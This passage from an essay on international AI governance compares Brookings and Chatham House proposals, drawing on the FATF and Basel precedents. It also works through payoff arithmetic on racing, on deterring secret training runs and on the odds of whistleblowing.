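Brookings, which discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, focuses mainly on competition rules, such as fair access to computing power, but the body it describes could in principle also set safety tests. One model for that body is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. A country that falls far enough short of those standards can end up on a blacklist, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with it. This is a good example of linkage, because access to the world's banks is valuable and other countries can restrict it without losing much themselves.

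In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree to anything so strong in normal times. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it sees no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Smaller powers worry more about access to AI than about restricting it. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after a disaster makes inaction too damaging.

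They recommend preparing before a disaster by drafting treaties, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, giving safety institutes emergency powers and setting up private channels between rival governments. They warn that governments that start from nothing during a crisis may produce bad rules, or none, and cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as an example.

Both sides cite Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. Brookings credits the G7 with creating the Basel Committee after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers had set it up in 1974, and it was the stricter rules that followed the crisis. This history fits the Chatham House argument better, because a body already existed when governments finally wanted to act. The Financial Action Task Force fits the Brookings argument better, because the G7 founded it without waiting for a comparable collapse.

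The payoffs from the race between two blocs help explain why a crisis could push governments either way. Suppose a government puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%, so it prefers to race. An accident that raised its estimate to 10% would make it prefer the agreement, because 10% is above the threshold of about 6%. But the accident might also convince it that AI is more powerful than it had thought. If winning now seemed worth 200 points instead of 150, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the government would keep racing.

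The Chatham House paper appeared in March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the other break-ins of that summer. Within months governments and companies had produced the White House accord and the Paris call, so alarming incidents do seem to speed up agreement. Neither document is binding, though. The incidents may not have been serious enough, or fear alone may not remove the obstacles between Washington and Beijing.

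The British government isn't waiting to find out, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to ratify a global AI agreement in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Waiting is also dangerous, because some of the disasters people fear, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

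### The profitable run and the secret run

None of the five arrangements in the table could make a determined developer stop a profitable training run. Suppose finishing the run is worth $20 billion more to the developer than stopping it. If easier paperwork, protection for reporting incidents and a place on a foreign register were together worth $3 billion, the developer would give them all up to finish the run.

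Losing future chips and all its foreign customers might cost the developer more than $20 billion. But it already has the chips it needs for this run, and customers abroad may want the finished model badly enough to press their governments to let it in. The developer's own government might also retaliate on its behalf. Chips with built-in rules could stop the run automatically, but the states with the most to gain from such runs would first have to agree to install them.

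Secrecy makes the run harder to deter. If others have a one in ten chance of discovering it, the threatened loss has to exceed $200 billion. They also have little time to discover it, because a training run may last only a few months, whereas inspectors could notice a tanker's missing tank at any point in 20 years. With a 2% chance of discovery each week, a 15-week run would escape notice about 74% of the time. The data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

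Waiving punishment also would not persuade a developer to reveal a secret training run, though aviation authorities use this approach to get pilots to report their own mistakes. The developer would lose its lead as soon as its rivals found out, and no regulator could restore it.

Employees have different incentives, since they share the danger but receive little of the profit. If 50 people knew about a run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 39%. The whistleblower channels in the Paris call could raise those odds, but the governments that host most of the leading developers haven't signed it.
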